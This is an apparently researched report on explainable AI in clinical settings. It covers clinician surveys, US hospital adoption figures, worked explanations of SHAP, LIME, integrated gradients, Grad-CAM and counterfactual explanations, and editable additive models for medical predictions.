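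The need for explanations may plausibly fade with use, but these interviews are weak evidence that it does. The researchers spoke to each clinician once. Eleven had used decision-support software that didn't involve AI, and the other three had used no computer-based tools of this kind, so they were predicting, not reporting, how they would feel about AI after long use. If they are right, a survey of people who have never used a model will overestimate how much they would want explanations later, and an explanation tool would help adoption most during the first few months.

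Clinicians may also want explanations mainly when they disagree with the model. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina a mock-up that displayed each patient's risk of treatment failure and the factors behind it. One clinician said she would open the explanation if she thought a patient's risk was low and the model rated it high, but probably not if she agreed with the model. Similarly, 16 of the 20 trainee radiologists and 10 of the senior radiologists said they would look at a model's explanation if it contradicted their diagnosis, and only three of all 46 participants in that study said they would distrust the model's diagnosis outright.

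Usage logs could understate how useful explanations are. Suppose a doctor opens the explanation only when she disagrees with the model, which happens with one patient in 20. The log will show that she left 95 per cent of the explanations unopened, even if the few she read prevented serious mistakes.

On a five-point scale, the staff gave the mock-up 4.33 for ease of use but 3.83 for explainability and transparency. One problem was that the timeline numbered the patient's visits instead of dating them. The model was a random forest, a collection of many decision trees, not a deep network. It wasn't running during the study, so the staff reacted to three prepared examples.

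### What kind of explanation they want

Clinicians and developers of explanation tools can mean quite different things by "explanation". Darla and colleagues showed 11 clinicians mock alerts recommending a change of intravenous fluid. Seven preferred a fuller alert that gave the reasons for the recommendation and linked to the study behind it. Such an alert explains why the treatment might help, but not how the algorithm decided that this patient should have it, so its maker could write it without an explanation tool. Eight of the 11 also preferred an alert that didn't mention AI, which would be odd if they wanted to know how the recommendation was produced. However, the alerts differed in several ways, so nobody can be sure which differences the clinicians were responding to.

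Other clinicians want to know what to do next. One of the HIV staff said that the model's risk score added little, because the patient's viral load already showed the risk, and that a breakdown of the score would be more useful. If 15 per cent of a patient's risk came from homelessness, the clinician could ask a social worker to find housing. A feature attribution method can produce such a percentage, but, as in the tutoring example, the percentage does not measure how much housing the patient would reduce the risk. A colleague at the same clinic, however, had no interest in the weights of individual factors.

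Mingels and Penders (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands for *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their usual work, while the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. AI experts who design explanations for clinicians may therefore give them information they weren't looking for.

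Developers have also used explanation tools to find faults in their models. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations. Most of the explanation tools in use there were for engineers doing this work, not for the people affected by the models' decisions. The interviews are now old, and they covered many industries besides medicine. The Dutch interviews are more recent but don't measure how often developers use such tools. If developers still use them mainly to find faults, the tools could speed up adoption by improving products before any doctor sees them, and surveys of doctors would not detect that effect.

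### Doctors without access to AI

*Augmenting, Not Replacing* (2025) reports a 2024 survey of 193 Italian clinicians and medical physicists, most of them in fields that rely on imaging. Its abstract lists trust, explainability and limited availability as major obstacles. In the detailed results, though, the main barrier was that AI was not available at the respondent's workplace, an answer given by 40 per cent of the clinicians and 12 per cent of the medical physicists. Respondents instead cited results that people cannot interpret as one of the risks of AI. When asked about their institutions, they mostly blamed a lack of money and the attitude of management.

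Access was also a problem in a 2024 survey of 1,049 physicians in 50 countries and territories. Fewer than three in ten had used AI tools in healthcare. Respondents named a lack of infrastructure and resources more often than any other barrier, including lack of trust. Doctors whose institutions had bought AI were far more likely to use it.

Doctors' attitudes may have little influence on what hospitals buy. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, 65 per cent of doctors said they had no direct influence on their practice's decisions about technology. A hospital manager could still have rejected a product because doctors distrusted it or because its maker couldn't explain it, and a doctor who answers that AI is "not available" may not know why.

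### How many hospitals use predictive AI

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71 per cent of US hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024, up from 66 per cent in 2023. Their data come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of hospital computer systems. Most hospitals with predictive AI used it to predict risks for inpatients, such as sepsis. Adoption varied widely by type of hospital.

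| Hospitals with lower use | Share using predictive AI, 2024 | Hospitals with higher use | Share using predictive AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | More than 400 beds | 96% |
| Rural | 56% | Urban | 81% |
| Independent | 37% | Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% |
| Other record software | 50% | Record software from the market leader | 90% |

Federal rules on medical devices and record software are the same for small rural hospitals as for large urban ones, and they mostly bind software makers, not hospitals. Explanation requirements in these rules are therefore unlikely to account for much of the gap between 37 and 86 per cent. Money, staff and suppliers are likelier causes. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, compared hospitals that were otherwise similar in size, ownership, location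 and finances. In 2025, hospitals that belonged to a system were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than independent ones. Hospitals with record software from Epic, the market leader, were 21 points more likely to use it than those with other software. Hospitals with high operating margins had a 13-point advantage.

Even under the same legal requirements, use of the models differs widely between hospitals with different suppliers and resources. Opacity might still reduce use, because it could discourage all hospitals equally.

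"Predictive AI" in these surveys is a much broader category than deep learning. Chang and colleagues include models that use traditional statistics, and the 2025 questionnaire gives as an example APACHE IV, a score for how ill an intensive-care patient is. A hospital could therefore count as a user without having any deep networks. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 52 per cent of hospitals in the 2024 data had machine-learning models in their records, while another 16 per cent had only simpler predictive models there. Almost a quarter of the hospitals with predictive models in their records therefore had none that used machine learning. The 52 per cent may also include hospitals without deep networks, since machine learning includes methods such as decision trees.

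Image interpretation is a better indication of deep learning use, because most current software for it uses deep networks. In the 2025 survey, 55 per cent of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images. This is consistent with the 17 per cent of physicians who used assistive diagnosis, because a hospital counts as a user if it has one program in one department, even if most of its doctors never see the output.

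The estimates are also uncertain because only about half of hospitals answered each survey, 51 per cent in 2024 and 55 per cent in 2025. The researchers gave extra weight to the types of hospital that answered less often, but this can't correct for differences in who responds within each type. If small rural hospitals with an AI programme are more likely to return the form than similar ones without, the estimate for small rural hospitals will be too high.

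Small changes in method also affect the results. In 2025, 57 per cent of hospitals reported predictive AI in their electronic records, down from 71 per cent in 2024. So many hospitals probably did not switch their models off. For the 2024 figure, Chang and colleagues left out hospitals that answered "don't know", whereas Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users in 2025. The questionnaire had changed too. The 2025 figure was 69 per cent when predictive AI outside the records was included.

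### Whether hospitals test their models

Many hospitals check predictive models on their own patients. According to Chang and colleagues, 82 per cent of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, and 74 per cent had tested for bias. They also report that 79 per cent evaluated or monitored models after putting them into use.

Fewer hospitals tested all or most of their models. The share that did was 71 per cent for accuracy and 57 per cent for bias, although both had risen since 2023. On bias, 21 per cent of respondents answered "don't know".

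Doctors rank validation above explanation, and according to these figures, most hospitals do at least some validation. But a test for accuracy could range from a quick look at last month's alerts to a careful study. The figures also don't show how many hospitals rejected a model after testing it, or asked its maker for explanations.

Validation might also slow adoption. Everson and colleagues studied hospitals that either had generative AI in their records in 2024 or planned to add it within a year. Hospitals that tested most or all of their predictive models for accuracy and bias and also monitored them were 12 percentage points less likely to already have generative AI than hospitals that did only one of these things. Everson and colleagues suggest that some of the more thorough hospitals were waiting for stronger evidence. If so, a hospital that seems to be delaying because a model is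 opaque may instead want to test it first.

### What the spread of language models can show

Generative AI, which includes language models, has spread faster than predictive AI did. In 2024, 32 per cent of hospitals had it built into their electronic records, and another 25 per cent planned to add it within a year. By 2025, the share had nearly doubled, to 61 per cent. Richwine and colleagues report that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in some form in 2025. They describe this as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 survey counted only AI built into the records.

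The most common use of AI was drafting notes from recordings of consultations, which 73 per cent of hospitals did. Nobody can follow how a language model gets from the recording to the note, so hospitals have adopted at least some models whose reasoning is hidden.

However, a draft note is easier to check than most predictions. The doctor was in the room and can correct a wrong dose or a missing symptom without knowing why the model made the mistake. She can't check a 30 per cent risk of sepsis this way, because the event hasn't happened yet. Software that only drafts notes also generally falls outside the FDA's device rules, so its rapid growth is weak evidence of how explanation requirements affect products subject to them.

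A demand for explanations could explain the slower growth of diagnostic AI, but other factors could explain it equally well. Diagnostic software often needs review as a medical device, its errors can do more harm, and fewer doctors have a use for it. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, 80 per cent of physicians said that help with documentation was relevant to their practice, compared with 54 per cent for assistive diagnosis.

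None of these counts can show how fast use would have grown without explanation requirements. Without such requirements, the share of hospitals using AI for medical images might have been 56 or 75 per cent instead of 55. It might even have been lower, if the information that makers have to provide reassured some buyers.

Comparing the years before and after a new rule doesn't settle the question either. The HTI-1 disclosure rule took effect in January 2025, between the two hospital surveys, and the use of generative AI in hospital records still nearly doubled. But HTI-1 didn't require explanations of individual outputs, and language models were improving and spreading throughout the economy at the same time. The rule also applied nationwide, so there was no similar group of American hospitals without it to use as a comparison.

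Researchers could learn more by asking people who buy software for hospitals to choose between pairs of hypothetical products that differ in price, accuracy, trial evidence and whether they explain their outputs. Buyers would then have to weigh these features against each other and could not call them all important. If they often chose a less accurate product because it came with explanations, their choices would show how much accuracy they were willing to give up. They might still choose differently when spending real money.

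## How post-hoc explanation tools work

Between February 2016 and November 2017, researchers published five of the best-known methods for explaining a trained model's outputs. All five measure how the output depends on the inputs, but they define that dependence differently. Two methods can therefore give different explanations of the same prediction even if both work as designed.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of a complication from two test results, A and B. With neither result available, it predicts 10 per cent, the average for all patients. It predicts 20 per cent with only A, 15 per cent with only B and 45 per cent with both. Together the results raise the predicted risk by 35 percentage points, far more than the 10 and 5 points they add separately, so there is no obvious way to divide the rise between them.

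### Shapley values

Game theorists faced the same problem when they asked how partners should share a joint profit. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed imagining the partners joining one at a time, recording how much the profit rises as each one joins, and averaging each partner's increases over every possible order.

The two test results can arrive in two orders. If A comes first, it raises the risk from 10 to 20 per cent, and B then raises it to 45, so A gets 10 points and B gets 25. If B comes first, B gets 5 points and A gets 30. A's average is (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points and B's is (25 + 5) / 2 = 15 points, which add up to the full rise of 35.

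For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that does not include i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the prediction when only those inputs are available. The sum runs over every such set. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is the change in the prediction when i is added to S.

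Several researchers had already applied this formula to prediction models when Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the version known as SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of scores, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. First, the scores and the starting prediction add up exactly to the model's output. Second, a missing input gets a score of zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score does not fall.

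For one patient, SHAP gives each input a positive or negative score that shows how far the input moved the prediction from the average. Software usually draws these scores as bars. Analysts can also average the size of each input's scores over many patients to rank the inputs for the whole model, which turns local explanations into a global one.

In a linear model whose inputs are independent, an input's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. American lenders that use a points-based credit score can find the reasons for a refusal in much the same way.

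Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical for other models as the number of inputs grows, because n inputs form 2ⁿ different sets. With 20 inputs, there are 1,048,576 sets. If the software fills in the unavailable inputs with values from each of 100 other patients, it has to run the model 100 times for each set, or about 105 million times in total. At 1,000 predictions a second, explaining one patient's risk would take about 29 hours.

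Most software therefore estimates the scores from a sample. The simplest way is to draw a random order, add the patient's inputs one at a time and record how much each one changes the prediction. If the inputs not yet added take their values from one other patient, an order of 20 inputs takes 21 predictions, so 1,000 orders take 21,000, or 21 seconds at the same speed. More orders bring the estimates closer to the exact values, but two runs for the same patient will give slightly different scores.

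Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of feature sets and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer model predictions than earlier sampling methods for similar accuracy. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms, some of which work for only one type of model. One fast method for collections of decision trees has no sampling error. Deep SHAP, the version for deep networks, passes scores backwards through the layers, which is fast but gives only an approximation.

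### How the baseline changes the scores

Most networks cannot run with an input left blank, so the software has to fill each gap. Chen and colleagues describe three common ways to do this, which can lead to very different scores.

The simplest baseline is a fixed value, such as zero for every input. In one example, a linear model makes a prediction from a man's height, weight and gender. If the data code men as 0 and women as 1, being male gets a score of 0. Reversing the codes changes the score to −10, although the model makes the same prediction for the same man. Using average values as the baseline avoids this problem, but the average gender is half male and half female, which describes nobody in the data.

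Software can also take the missing values from other people chosen at random, which gives what Chen and colleagues call marginal Shapley values. This method can create unrealistic combinations, such as a very tall man with a child's weight, and the model may give odd outputs for them. But an input the model never uses always gets a score of zero, which helps developers see what the model's formula depends on.

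Conditional Shapley values avoid the unrealistic combinations by using only values that are plausible given the known inputs. If the man's height is known, the software fills in weights typical of men that tall. But correlated inputs then share the credit, even if the model doesn't use all of them. Chen and colleagues cite a model that predicted the risk of death without using body mass index. Conditional values still made the index look very important, because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

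Credit sharing can help someone looking for discrimination, because it may show that a model relies on ethnicity through other variables. It would mislead someone who took the scores as a list of the variables in the formula, the mistake Rudin warned about with the COMPAS score. Conditional values are also harder to calculate, because few people in a dataset will have exactly the same height, and fewer still will match on ten inputs. Analysts therefore often train a second deep network to fill the gaps in the first one's inputs.

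The explanation also depends on the comparison group. Suppose an 80-year-old has a high predicted risk of dying within a year. If the tool compares her with all adults, her age will probably account for most of that risk. If it compares her only with other 80-year-olds, her age will get no marginal score, and the explanation will consist of whatever else is unusual about her. Both explanations are correct, but a doctor needs to know which comparison group the software used.

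*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) concluded that these differences make the proof of uniqueness meaningless. That is a fair criticism of how people use the proof. The proof shows that Shapley values are the only suitable scores once someone has decided how to fill the gaps, but it does not establish how to fill them.

The problem also affects text. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes a deep network that rated the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Two common ways of filling in missing words both ranked "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential, though they often misranked "plot" and "but" compared with the ranking the paper treats as faithful.

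### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simple model that imitates the complex one around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps, which work for any type of model:

1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make many altered copies by deleting random words or greying out random patches.
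3. Run the complex model on each copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a linear regression with a few terms, that predicts the outputs from the parts present in each copy.

In symbols, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the complex model, z an altered copy and π(z) its weight. The term Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues use to limit the number of words or patches in the explanation. The coefficients of g show which parts of the input mattered most to the complex model near this case.

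The patient with the two test results has only four possible copies. Suppose the original has a weight of 1, each copy with one result has 0.5, and the copy with neither has 0.2. The best-fitting linear model starts from 0 per cent and adds 24 points for A and 19 for B. It predicts 43 per cent for the patient instead of 45, because a model that only adds points cannot reproduce the extra effect of having both results.

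SHAP gave the same patient 20 and 15 points. The difference comes entirely from the weights, which the LIME user chooses by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make this kind of regression return Shapley values, and Kernel SHAP uses them. These weights force the simple model to match the predictions of 10 and 45 per cent exactly. Such differences could be one reason for the conflicting explanations that Rahman and colleagues showed to intensive-care staff.

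Ribeiro and colleagues imagined LIME helping a doctor judge a diagnosis of flu by listing sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Their real examples show more clearly how LIME helps developers. One model sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with an accuracy of 94 per cent on test data. LIME showed that the model was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The test messages had the same headers, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

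On a laptop in 2016, LIME took less than three seconds to explain a prediction from a collection of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. It took about ten minutes for an image network, which is slower to run. Today's computers are much faster, but having to run the model so many times is still a disadvantage.

The explanation also depends on how the user divides the input. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model calls photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, greying out patches cannot reveal this, since the tint is in every patch. A linear model may also fit badly if the complex model's output changes sharply near the case. The software can measure how well the linear model fits the altered copies and show the user the result.

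### Integrated gradients

LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the model's inputs and outputs, but integrated gradients also uses slopes calculated inside the network. The slope, or gradient, for an input is how much the output changes per small change in that input. Software can calculate the slopes for every pixel of an image in one backward pass through the network, much as it does for the weights during training.

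Giving the most credit to the inputs with the steepest slopes fails when the output has levelled off. For example, a predicted risk might rise with a blood test result up to some threshold and then stay flat. For a patient well above the threshold, the slope is zero, so the test result would get no credit even though it is the reason her predicted risk is high.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by averaging the slopes along a path. The software starts from a baseline with no information, such as a black image, and changes it in small equal steps into the actual input. At each step it calculates the slope for every input. The score for input i is

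IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network, x the actual input, x′ the baseline and α the fraction of the path covered so far. In words, an input's score is its total change from the baseline multiplied by its average slope along the way.

This method applies to tests A and B if each goes gradually from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). A risk of 10 + 10A + 5B + 20AB per cent gives the same four predictions as before. A's slope is 10 + 20B, so it rises steadily from 10 to 30 as B goes from 0 to 1, and averages 20. B's slope rises from 5 to 25 and averages 15. These averages are the scores, and they match the earlier ones. Using only the slopes at the end of the path would give 30 and 25, which add up to 55 points instead of 35.

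Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the scores always add up to the difference between the network's output for the actual input and its output for the baseline, a property they call completeness. Developers can use this as a simple check, because if the sum is clearly off, the steps were too large. Between 20 and 300 steps are usually enough to get within 5 per cent. This takes far less computation than estimating Shapley values for an image. A small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so a single random order would take about 10,000 runs.

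Integrated gradients does not always agree with Shapley values, even when both use the same baseline. Suppose a model's output is the smaller of two inputs, one of which goes from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. The first input is smaller all along the straight path that integrated gradients follows, so the method gives it all the credit. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

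The paper that introduced integrated gradients argued that it was the only method of its kind to meet certain mathematical requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers later found counterexamples to this claim. It provides four new sets of requirements, each of which only integrated gradients meets within a class of similar methods. This is unlikely to affect developers who use the method, but it is a reason not to choose a tool just because of a uniqueness proof.

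For an image, the output is a map with a score for every pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. High scores clustered on a few spots that appeared to be lesions. The edges of the lesions counted towards the predicted grade and their centres counted against it, which suggested the network was responding to the boundaries.

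The choice of baseline also affects the scores here. A pixel that is black in both the baseline and the actual image has not changed, so it scores zero however important it is. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so a black baseline could give little credit to the dark area that shows a collapsed lung. A developer could try a grey or random-noise baseline, but that might change the map for reasons unrelated to the patient.

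### Grad-CAM

The heat maps that radiologists see most often come from Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed for convolutional networks. These networks detect patterns by passing small filters over an image. Filters in the first layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and those in later layers to larger structures such as parts of objects. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that shows how strongly its pattern appears in each area of the image.

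Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, because its patterns are the most meaningful and the grid still records where they are. After this layer, many networks mix all the numbers together and lose the locations. The software first calculates how much the score for a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, would change with each number in a feature map. The average of these slopes is the map's weight:

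αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

where y is the score for the diagnosis, Aₖ(i, j) the number in row i and column j of feature map k, and Z the number of cells in the grid. The software then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative totals with zero:

heat map = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ)

Suppose there are two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. In one cell the maps have the values 4 and 1, so the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and the cell appears warm. In another cell they have the values 1 and 6, so the total is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.7. This becomes zero, so the cell stays blank.

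The heat map is coarse because it has only as many cells as the last layer's grid. In VGG, a widely used image network of the time, the grid was 14 by 14. The software stretches and smooths the map to cover the original image, so it looks more detailed than it is. On a chest X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each cell would cover 2.5 centimetres. The map could show that the network responded to the upper right lung, but not whether it responded to a small nodule there or to a rib beside it.

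Replacing negative totals with zero also removes evidence against the diagnosis. Selvaraju and colleagues did this because areas with negative totals probably belong to other categories. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "cat" should highlight only the cat. But a radiologist may want to know which features made pneumonia less likely, and a standard Grad-CAM map doesn't show them. The map's values also don't add up to the network's output, so a bright red area does not correspond to a specific number of percentage points.

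Grad-CAM is popular partly because it requires very little computation. It takes one run of the network and part of one backward pass, so a hospital system could produce a map for every scan with almost no delay. Selvaraju and colleagues combined it with a pixel-level method to get sharper pictures. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for radiologists, describes newer variants, including Grad-CAM++, which copes better with several lesions in one image, and Score-CAM, which doesn't use gradients.

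### Counterfactual explanations

The methods described so far estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. A counterfactual explanation instead states what would have to be different for the model to give another result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank telling an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved his loan if he had earned £45,000. The EU Court of Justice has since suggested this type of explanation for automated credit decisions.

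To find a counterfactual for a deep network, the software uses the same procedure as in training, but it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the inputs. It looks for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, f(x′) the model's output for the altered one, and y′ the desired output. The first part is large if the altered input fails to produce the desired result, and d is the distance from the original. The software gradually raises λ until the output is close enough to the target.

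Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each input by how much that input usually varies between people, then adding up the results. They measure this variation by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the input's median value. Suppose it is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt, and that the applicant could have got the loan either by raising his income by £15,000 or by cutting his debt by £8,000, from £12,000 to £4,000. The income change has a distance of 1.5 and the debt change has a distance of 2, so the software will report the income change, even though he may find it much easier to pay off some of the debt.

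Searching for the counterfactual with the smallest total change across inputs tends to leave most inputs as they are, so the explanation can be a single sentence. However, the smallest total change is not always the most useful one. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which the software can find by starting the search from different random points.

The choice of distance measure can determine whether an explanation is sensible or absurd. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. With a cruder measure, one counterfactual gave a student a negative grade average. With the recommended measure, the grade averages stayed the same and the search changed only the exam scores and, for the Black students, their race. One student would have had an average prediction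 if their exam score had been 33.5 instead of 28 and they had been "white". The changes to race showed that the network's predictions depended on it, but Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant.

The method has also been applied to a network that predicts diabetes among women of Pima heritage. In a typical result, a woman would have a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a test were 154.3. This is not medical advice, because the method assumes that each measurement can change without affecting the others, and it shows what would change the network's score, not what would prevent diabetes.

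Counterfactuals are harder to produce for images. A change to the pixels that is too small to see may reverse a network's output, but it would explain nothing to a radiologist. The software therefore has to restrict its search to realistic images. For example, it might alter a high-risk mammogram until the network rates it as low-risk, and show that the lesion has become smaller and smoother. The radiologist then depends on a second model to produce a realistic mammogram.

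### Which methods medical researchers use

In cancer imaging, researchers mostly use Grad-CAM and SHAP. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis et al., 2026) reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024, of which 305 relied on post-hoc explanations alone. Of those 305, 163 mainly used visual methods, most often Grad-CAM and its close relatives (73 studies). Another 111 used methods that score the inputs, most notably SHAP. Only six explained predictions by example, a category that includes counterfactuals.

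The choice of tool depended on the type of scan. Grad-CAM appeared in 19 of the 46 mammography studies and SHAP in about three. Among the 139 CT studies, 50 used SHAP and 29 used Grad-CAM. One likely reason is that many researchers first convert a scan into a table of measurements, such as a tumour's size, shape and texture, and SHAP's list of scores suits a table better than Grad-CAM's heat map does. SHAP has become more common and overtook the visual methods in some years.

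These counts describe research rather than hospital practice. Only 45 of the 371 studies reported connecting their model to a decision-support system. Fotopoulos and colleagues selected studies that focused on explaining or trusting a model, so the counts do not measure the share of all cancer-imaging models that come with explanations.

### Software packages

A developer can apply most of these methods with free software and a few lines of code, so licence fees are unlikely to keep explanations out of a medical product. The main packages differ in which models they support and in how clear it is that they are still being developed.

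The SHAP package calculates Shapley values for any model, with faster routines for linear models, decision trees and deep networks. The package sometimes uses only a sample of the background data that the user supplies as a comparison group. Version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, now logs a message when it does so (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026).

Captum, which began at Facebook, is for models built with PyTorch, a common deep learning framework. It includes integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and several versions of SHAP, so a developer can compare them on one network. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, version 0.8.0 improved the tools for scoring the parts of a language model's prompt and added ways to trace an output back to influential training examples. According to the same notes, the next major version would deprecate Captum Insights, the package's visual display.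 Captum requires Python 3.10 or later, according to its *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* page. There is less evidence of recent work on Captum than on SHAP.

Microsoft's InterpretML includes LIME and SHAP but is best known for explainable boosting machines, readable models developed from the risk curves Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. Its developers released version 0.7.7 on 14 March 2026 (NewReleases, *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7*, 2026). It also has a version for R, a programming language many social scientists use, dated February 2026 (CRAN, *Fit Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, 2026).

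IBM released AI Explainability 360, a broader collection of tools, in 2019. Besides LIME and SHAP, it includes methods that find typical examples in a dataset, produce explanations similar to counterfactuals and build readable rules. Its range makes it useful for teaching and for comparing approaches. It shows no comparable sign of active maintenance in 2026, so a company that builds a medical product on it may have to maintain the code itself.

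### Matching methods to audiences

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* recommends choosing a method by the clinical question and the audience. It suggests Grad-CAM for seeing where a network responds, LIME for explaining a single prediction and SHAP for finding patterns across a group of patients. The division between LIME and SHAP is partly habit, since both explain single predictions and SHAP scores are just easier to combine. If two methods highlight very different parts of a scan, the review advises radiologists to look at the validation data and ask the supplier about the discrepancy, rather than pick the map that matches their own opinion.

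The table extends this advice to the other people who ask for reasons. It applies only once someone has tested whether the explanations are faithful to the model. It leaves out hospital managers, who have less use for the explanations themselves.

| Method | Question it answers | Audience it suits best | What that audience should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, one case | How did each input move this prediction away from the average? | Clinicians working from patient records | Who the patient is being compared with |
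| SHAP, many cases | Which inputs does the model depend on most? | Developers, regulators and journal reviewers | How the software filled in missing inputs, and that the scores are not causal effects |
| LIME | Which words, patches or values mattered most near this case? | Developers looking for faults | The result varies with the settings and the random sample |
| Integrated gradients | How much did each pixel or word add, compared with a blank input? | Developers of deep networks | Pixels that match the baseline get no credit |
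| Grad-CAM | Roughly where in the image is the evidence for this diagnosis? | Radiologists and other image specialists | The map is coarse and omits evidence against the diagnosis |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have to change for a different result? | Patients, applicants and others affected by a decision | It is one of several possible changes, and making it may not improve their health |

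## Readable models and other ways to support a decision

A hospital that needs reasons for a model's outputs can use a model that people can read, or it can give doctors other evidence for judging an output, such as similar past cases. Neither option requires computing reasons after the model is trained.

### Additive models

The explainable boosting machine, the readable model in Microsoft's InterpretML package, gives each input its own curve. To make a prediction, it reads one number off each curve and adds them up:

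score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here x₁ to xₖ are the inputs, such as age and temperature, β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve learned from the data. The last term covers a few pairs of inputs whose effects depend on each other. In logistic regression, every curve is a straight line and there are usually no pairs. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is the logarithm of the odds, and the software converts it into a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

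Doctors can edit these curves as well as read them. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program for doing this. A physician on the team used it to check a model, based on data from 26,564 patients, that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. The temperature curve was high at both ends, as it should be, because fever and a very low temperature can both be signs of sepsis. It was mostly flat between 100 and 104°F but dipped between 103 and 104. The physician knew no medical reason for the dip and suspected that doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, so that some children's sepsis treatment fell outside the period the model covered. The team then flattened that part of the curve.

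Suppose a child has a temperature of 103.5°F, the constant is −3.0 and the other inputs add 1.0. Before the edit, a temperature in the dip adds only 0.4, for a total of −1.6, or a 17 per cent risk. After the edit it adds 0.8, so the total is −1.2 and the risk is 23 per cent. If the hospital's alarm goes off at 20 per cent, it would call staff to this child only after the edit.

GAM Changer also shows how each edit changes accuracy and which patients it affects. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk fell sharply for patients over 100, and the team raised it to the level of slightly younger patients. This edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004, and the model wrongly classed two more of the 28 affected patients in the sample as high-risk. The team also removed the asthma effect.

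The quality of an edit depends on the editor's knowledge, and experts can disagree. Seven data scientists tried the program on a loan model that gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying. Five thought the pattern made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five removed it anyway, and a third would not change it without asking a finance expert. One participant worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted to the model. Correlated inputs can also undo an edit. If a hospital removes the effect of asthma but the model also has a curve for inhaler prescriptions, some of the false reassurance may remain in that curve.

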